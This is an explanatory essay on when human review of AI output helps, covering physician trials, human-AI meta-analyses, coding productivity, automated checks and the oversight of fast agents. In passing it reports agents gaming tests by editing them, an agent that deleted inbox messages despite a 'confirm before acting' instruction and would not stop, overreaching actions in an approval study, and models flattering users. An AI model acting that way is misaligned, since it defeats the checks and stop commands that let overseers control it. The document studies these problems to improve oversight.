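| 20% | 11.6% | $79.00 | $4,979 |

In the first row, ten of 1,000 items are wrong. The reviewer fixes five of them but spoils about twenty others, which more than doubles the error rate. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, even a free review helps only when p/(1 − p) is greater than f/d, which here means that at least about 4% of the items must be wrong. The lay users in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected about 20% of the assistant's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. At those rates, their checking would have made the answers worse unless the assistant was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

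In the last column, a missed error costs $50,000 but a spoiled item still costs only $1,000. A radiologist looking for tumours might face a similar imbalance, since wrongly overruling a clean result leads to an unnecessary second scan, while missing a tumour can be fatal. But if a spoiled item also costs $50,000, as it might when someone changes the dose of a dangerous drug, the review at a 1% error rate loses $745. High stakes therefore justify a review only if the reviewer's mistakes do much less damage than the model's, or are rare enough.

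As the model improves, the reviewer will probably correct a smaller share of its errors, because the remaining errors are harder to spot and someone who has just seen a hundred correct items in a row expects the next one to be correct too.

A company can reduce the number of spoiled items, for example by having the reviewer send each proposed correction to a second expert. Suppose the second expert charges $20, approves nine in ten of the good corrections and blocks three in four of the bad ones. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer proposes changes to 4.4% of the items, so the second check adds 88 cents to the average cost of a review. The value of a review rises from $1 to almost $12.

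### Physicians with and without a model

In medicine, researchers have compared physicians who use a model with physicians who don't and with the model alone. The best-known early trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

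The physicians had access to a language model that diagnosed better than they did, but it barely helped them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their own first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The study didn't test these explanations.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to test whether a more structured way of working would help. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other group first wrote their answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the chat, read the model's analysis and decided whether to change anything. The model also produced a table of where it and the clinician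 agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues report that the model alone scored an average of 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and 90% in the abstract, which appears to be the median, rounded. The clinicians' scores are averages, so they should be compared with 87%. The abstract's figure makes the clinicians look further behind the model than they were. Neither group's score differed significantly from the model's, but the model's score came from only 30 answers, which is too few to detect a gap of a few points.

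The clinicians did much better with the model than those in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow. They may be right, but experience with generative AI may also have helped, since only 8% of their participants had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The group that answered first shows how often the model's advice made an answer worse. Here the model reviewed the clinician's work, the reverse of the usual roles. On the four points for final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13. Scores could have risen in 85 of the 146 cases, because clinicians had a perfect score in only 61 before they saw the model's analysis. If they had started with perfect scores in 140 cases, the same advice could have improved at most six.

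This trial also tested the remedy for anchoring suggested earlier, which is to have experts record a diagnosis before they see the model's. Clinicians who answered first scored about nine percentage points lower on the diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the model's analysis first, and they took about a minute longer per case (a minute and a half excluding those who didn't follow the instructions). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, similarly reports that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first.

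A model that scores 87% is usually worth following, so anchoring on its answer mostly helps. The two trials with planted errors had far more bad recommendations, and recording a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer might have protected the physicians in them. The better order therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, and a hospital that doesn't know its model's error rate can't safely adopt either one.

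The model also anchored on the clinician's answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of cases where it had already received them, its "independent" analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not received them. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should probably ask for it in a separate chat, without mentioning a diagnosis.

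Larger reviews of the medical evidence are mostly inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, physicians scored about five points higher with a model than without one. Documentation quality also improved, but the factual error rate remained at about 26% to 36%. Physicians working with a model did not save time overall, and they did not always do better than the model alone.

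### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) goes beyond medicine, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than language models. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

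On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks they discuss show the difference. Both had the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

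| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by four points, so people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to gain 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it.

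Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have been a sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the second effect to −0.20.

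AI agents did nearly all the work for the new analysis, including searching, reading and extracting numbers, so the analysis is itself an example of the problem. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company recheck 30 at each stage. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions to keep a paper based on its abstract and 83% of those based on the full text, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent ones.

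Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is also slightly biased against the combination. In a small experiment, whichever scored higher may have been partly lucky. An employer also has to choose between a person and an AI before knowing which will do better.

These averages don't mean that people should stop working with AI on every task it does better. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. For instance, an expert could decide what a report should argue and let the model draft the background section, instead of rereading a report that the model wrote alone.

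Conversation may also help more than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in a chat with one of two older models. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people chatting with GPT-4o did better than either. They went from wrong to right on an estimated 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. In another set of experiments, people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. They gained only when the AI was right, and did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. The tasks and people also differed between the two sets of experiments, so the chat may not fully explain the difference in results.

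Expert editing can also improve writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. This fits the 2024 analysis, which found better results for creating content than for making decisions, and better results on tasks where people are stronger than the AI.

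A reviewer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the model's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AIs made the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs tended to make different mistakes. But a hospital would have to pay for several opinions on each case.

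### Should physicians stop checking?

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that people should stop reviewing a superior model's medical answers if their review makes the answers worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, was published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that having people correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

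*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises the evidence given by Emanuel and his co-authors. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. They also cite the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and research showing that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. They add that physicians who rely on AI may lose some of their skill.

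The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a fair question about what patients want, but it isn't evidence against the claim about accuracy.

A better objection is that the evidence comes mostly from simulated cases. The essay acknowledges this, and also that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features. Direct comparisons between a model alone and physicians using one have often been inconclusive. The trial by Everett and colleagues found a gap of two to five points, which was not significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*,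 a 2026 experiment, found that assisted physicians did slightly better than the AI alone, but the result was also compatible with their doing much worse or much better.

Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A physician who overrules the model only to order a cheap extra test may lower its average score and still save lives, as in the tumour example. The essay's argument is strongest for routine decisions where mistakes in either direction do similar harm. Vinod Khosla, one of the essay's authors, has invested in OpenAI, and he and his co-author Neal Khosla have financial ties to the medical AI company Curai Health.

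### What checking costs programmers

The formula used a fixed cost of $5 per review. But in software, review can be most of the cost of the work, because a model can write code much faster than a person can understand it.

Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand. With a model, it takes five minutes to write the request and 25 minutes to review the code, and if the code isn't good enough the programmer discards it and spends the hour anyway. If that happens 20% of the time, the average is 42 minutes, a saving of 30%. If it happens 70% of the time, the average is 72 minutes, and the programmer would have been faster without the model. (These figures are made up.)

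Checking AI output may have slowed experts down in an early trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) reports that METR attributed the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

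That result is now out of date because the tools have changed a lot. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger.

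One problem with METR's experiment is that the programmers who expected AI to help the most avoided it. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more of them refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

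Suppose every task takes ten hours by hand, and that with AI half of them take 9.5 hours and the other half take two. AI then cuts the total time by 42.5%. If programmers submit only the first kind of task, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomise.

Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

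Surveys avoid these problems but have others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

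Even when a programmer saves time, someone else may have to do more checking, because on many teams a colleague has to review each change before it becomes part of the program. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. By May 2026, the gains for individuals had persisted, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't show whether AI caused the increases, but a manager who measures only how much each programmer produces would not notice them.

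### What a machine can check

Sometimes software can do much of the checking. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Both are inexpensive to run, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

This changes the value of a human review. Suppose 5% of a model's code changes are wrong and the tests catch four out of five of those. Of every 100 changes, 96 pass, and only one of these is wrong. Suppose the reviewer is the same as before, and corrects half of the errors, spoils 2% of the good work and costs $5 per review. Reviewing a change that had passed the tests would then lose almost $20 on average. If there were no tests, reviewing a change would gain $1 on average.

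It would then make more sense to have the expert check the tests. Paying an expert $500 to improve a test suite that will check 10,000 changes costs the company five cents per change. The expert might notice, for example, that every test of a refund program uses a single currency, so the program could get every two-currency refund wrong and still pass. Mistakes in tests can also make them reject correct code. Some agents cheat by editing the tests, so the agent must not be able to change them.

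FrontierCode's standard is whether a maintainer would merge the code. Code can pass its tests without meeting that standard, so a person still has to judge its quality.

A proof checker is more thorough than a test suite because a proof can cover every possible input. If Lean accepts a proof, an expert doesn't need to reread its hundreds of steps. But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim.

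Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer withdraw more than they have. A model writes this as "the balance after a withdrawal is never below zero" and proves it. But the model stores balances as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero up, and in Lean subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. A customer with $2 could therefore withdraw $5 and have a balance of $0. This satisfies the statement, but the bank loses $3. The proof is correct, so rereading it line by line would not reveal the problem. To notice it, someone would have to compare the statement with the bank's rule and know how Lean handles subtraction.

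## Can people supervise agents that work faster than they can read?

Test suites and proof checkers can't check most of what an agent does, so companies ask a person to watch it. But an agent that writes 50 words a second produces in one minute what takes about twelve minutes to read at 240 words a minute (both speeds are illustrative), and some people run several agents at once. Supervisors can't read all of that, so they have to choose what to look at, and they need enough skill and attention to recognise a problem.

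### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in factories where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over if it fails. Taking over requires practice, which automation removes, so a skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Taking over is also harder than ordinary work, because something has usually gone wrong and the normal actions may not fix it.

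Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would never get the chance to learn those skills. The same could happen to a programmer who has used agents since the first day of training.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. An employee whose agent suddenly asks whether to overwrite a file is in much the same position.

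Watching for rare faults is hard too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Many agents can be paused safely, which makes them easier to supervise in that respect than Bainbridge's hardest cases. A plane can't stop in the air, but an agent editing code can usually wait without harm while someone works out what it has done. However, stopping an agent doesn't undo payments or emails it has already sent.

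### How approval becomes routine

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents recreate Bainbridge's problem and make it worse. They start from the fact that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. The employee who wants the receipts filed must also judge whether each action is correct and safe, and foresee its possible consequences. This is how the products work, so the point needs little further evidence. The dual role matters because someone who wants a task finished has a reason to click "approve".

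Their next point is that there is too much to follow. An overseer would need to keep track of the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and what it sends to them, much of which appears quickly and then changes or disappears. The evidence for this is mainly interviews. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They found the agent's code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The interviews show that experienced people take such shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result. (Samir Passi is an author of both papers.)

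Mitchell and colleagues then argue that frequent requests make approval routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, which some users had granted to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

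These reports are good evidence that people turn approval off. They don't show how often careful approval prevents harm, because people are less likely to report problems that were prevented. They also don't show that people read less carefully as they get more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists that as a hypothesis for future research.

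If reviewers do become less careful as the number of requests grows, asking them about fewer actions can be safer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and software sends only the riskiest actions to a reviewer (these figures are made up).

| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
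| 50 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. That result also comes from a simulated reviewer, and whether it holds for real people depends on how quickly they tire. If the reviewer in the table still caught 60% of harmful actions after 200 requests, asking about everything would be best.

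### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, is often cited for this kind of effect. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed data from the 67 who completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone.

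The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. On new items they judged afterwards, their accuracy fell 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes.

Both scores come from tests that participants took just after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study started. On the tests at the start of each session, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). A lasting loss of skill should have shown up on those tests too. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the larger drop. The study also had no comparison group that took the tests without AI,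 so some of the drop might have happened anyway.

The best-known study of professionals involved 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study's design and results.

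The two groups of patients differed, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several of those differences. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which affects how many the doctors find.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

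| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. Alternatively, experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

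All three samples are small, and nobody in them was supervising an agent. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish result a "signal", its term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. Mitchell and colleagues have reason to worry about skill loss, but their slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than this evidence supports.

### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

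Mitchell and colleagues end their argument with a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output. If a developer treats approval as a sign of good work, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then scrutinise the next version even less.

This step is mostly inference. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them, which shows that approval can reward the wrong behavior. But they give no example of approvals from tired people making an agent harder to oversee, and they call the loop "potential".

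The loop also depends on developers training on those approvals without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, and take this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback can correct models. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because tired users' approvals would have less influence on training. A developer could test for the problem by having alert experts review a sample of approved actions before training on the approvals.

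### Remedies for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but mostly on tasks other than supervising agents.

One remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. Before reading an agent's plan for clearing out a shared drive, for example, an employee could list the folders that should stay. If the plan deletes one of them, the conflict is obvious. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that make people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, though users may like such systems less. But clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better when they saw a good model's analysis first. The remedy therefore makes most sense for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

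People can also review actions in batches. The agent finishes a unit of work, such as renaming a function throughout a program, and then shows all the changes together. Someone who approves 30 edits one by one may not notice that the agent missed a thirty-first. The omission is easier to see in a complete list. Because the agent acts before the review, batching suits only reversible work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents save checkpoints so that developers can reverse unwanted changes. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how much batching helps.

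Permission settings like Claude's limit which actions need approval, and are meant to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. The software has to enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

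Yan tested such limits with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action, and some had a model review the actions. The others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

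The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave less protection. About 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with roughly 46% under the model's review and 40% when people approved every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

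Eighteen prompts are too few to show what happens after several hundred, so the experiment doesn't refute the case for asking less often. But it shows that fatigue isn't the only problem. People who had to approve every action let through about two in five of those that overreached, on a task short enough that they had little reason to be tired.

Organisations can also plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Someone overseeing an expenses agent might occasionally see a receipt with a deliberately wrong total. A reviewer who missed several could take a break or get more training. The software must remove the false entry before it reaches the accounts.

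Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance about planted errors, and identifying each one afterwards, should reduce that risk. A manager also needs many planted errors to judge one person. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten might have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%, while one who catches 80 out of 100 probably has a rate between 71% and 87%. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

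Rotating people between tasks, with enforced breaks, limits how long anyone has to stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues base this approach on research about attention and older kinds of automation. But each new overseer arrives without knowing what the agent has been doing. The operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. Changing overseers between agent tasks would partly avoid the problem.

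Regular unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A company could similarly have its programmers write some code without an agent. But the Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the three months after it arrived, about 34 each, and still found fewer adenomas than before. If AI use caused that decline, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it.

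In the MIT study, participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to do better afterwards at spotting fakes without its help. This suggests making the AI ask questions instead of giving answers, but it was one of many exploratory correlations Rani and colleagues examined, so it needs a proper trial.

### Will the problem solve itself?

One objection to this argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. They are right about the difference between search engines and agents, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their other evidence, from people's reports of losing focus and a study of brain activity during essay writing, doesn't show that the effects will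 last. A better reply is that people are already adapting, some of them by turning the prompts off.

Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations and activity logs still depend on an attentive reader, and that no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule. This is a good answer to proposals that give people more to read, but a weaker one to tools that reduce the reading, such as automatic tests or a button that undoes the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the work such tools can take over.

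The third objection is that better-aligned models, which more reliably do what people intend, will need less watching. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight altogether, and that failures will always be possible because users have conflicting needs. They are right, but models can still improve enough to need less oversight per task. In the Princeton tests, newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones.

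A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures in total. If agents fail a tenth as often per task but a company gives them twenty times as much work, it will have twice as many failures. Each failure will also be harder to spot among so many successes. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

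### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this problem by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules don't address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision an agent makes.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents won't count as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of such a product, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that files expense receipts probably isn't high-risk,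 while one that decides who gets a university place probably is.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people. Article 14 could still be useful if organisations test whether their overseers can do what it describes. Teaching people about automation bias is easy but offers limited protection, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests. A university could instead plant errors in its admissions agent's decisions and count how many its staff overrule.

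## What do companies promise, and what do their terms disclaim?

Most people who supervise an agent learn from the company that sells it how much checking it needs. The company usually describes the agent on a launch page, which is meant to attract customers, and in terms of use, which set out who is responsible when something goes wrong. The description in the terms is often much more modest.

### Microsoft Copilot

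In spring 2026, people noticed that Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." The terms had been in effect since October 24, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). In them, Microsoft also warned that Copilot can make mistakes and told users not to rely on it for important advice, while welcoming them to "your personal AI companion."

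The terms covered the standalone Copilot apps and website, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many people use at work, unless a particular app stated otherwise. An accountant using Microsoft 365 Copilot at the office was normally under a different agreement, but the entertainment clause applied if the same accountant asked the consumer app about a tax deadline at home. *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, Briefly's repost of a Business Insider report, contrasts the clause with praise for Microsoft 365 Copilot by the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The clause didn't cover that product, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

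Microsoft replied in April that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, and that it would change the wording in its next update. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* also reports that Microsoft agreed an update was needed. Microsoft had kept the phrase through a thorough revision in October, though it may well have been a leftover. Microsoft's summary of the October changes describes the terms as rewritten and reorganized, with new rules for "Actions", the automated tasks Copilot carries out at a user's request.

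Those new rules matter more to someone who loses money, because they made users "solely responsible" for the Actions they requested and for any consequences. Microsoft also gave no warranty, and required users to cover its losses and legal costs if their use of Copilot led to a claim against the company. Suppose someone asks Copilot to cancel a June hotel booking, but it cancels their July one, and rebooking costs $400 more. Under these terms, the user pays the $400, and would still pay it if Microsoft dropped the word "entertainment".

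Microsoft (2026) describes the consumer product very differently in a transparency note dated August 18. Copilot now helps people "move from idea to finished work", and a feature called Cowork creates documents, sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. The user approves "sensitive actions" first. Microsoft encourages users to review all content before acting on it and to monitor agents' results closely. It also calls AI services "fallible and probabilistic" when explaining why its filters can't block all inappropriate content.

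This advice is more useful than the entertainment clause because it tells people what to do. But the note doesn't define "sensitive", so users can't tell from it which actions will go ahead without approval. Someone who reviews every document and watches every result is also still doing a good part of the work that the product is supposed to finish. Microsoft adds that it broadly considers Copilot to perform well if it does what users expect, so advertising that raises expectations makes that standard harder to meet.

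### Other agents sold in 2026

OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Its headings include "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control". Both can be true if the user sets limits and the agent works freely within them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which users set goals, decide what a Dot may do on its own and add custom rules. A separate check also takes place before a Dot acts.

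In December, OpenAI extended Dots to everyone on its $20-a-month plan. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, changed their description from "always-on agents" to "proactive personal assistants". In one example, a Dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

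In these examples, the agent searches freely but waits for approval before it asks for or spends money. This is sensible because a poor search does less damage than a bad purchase. However, someone who approves a purchase sees only what the Dot found, and wouldn't know if it had missed a cheaper offer.

Buyers also hear about these products from journalists, who can claim more for them than the seller does. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, describes Dots as able to work "without any supervision or assistance". That wording comes from the news site Engadget, and it leaves out the approvals. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents Dots as a competitor to Meta's agent. Such competition may tempt companies to promise more independence too.

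OpenAI emphasises control more when it sells to businesses. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence as a "battle-tested" product for agents that answer questions, "take approved actions" and escalate. In the announcement, OpenAI describes the challenge for businesses as making agents reliable enough for high-value work, which is close to what the Princeton researchers argued. OpenAI launched a workplace agent, ChatGPT Work, the same month and stressed that the user decides what it can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

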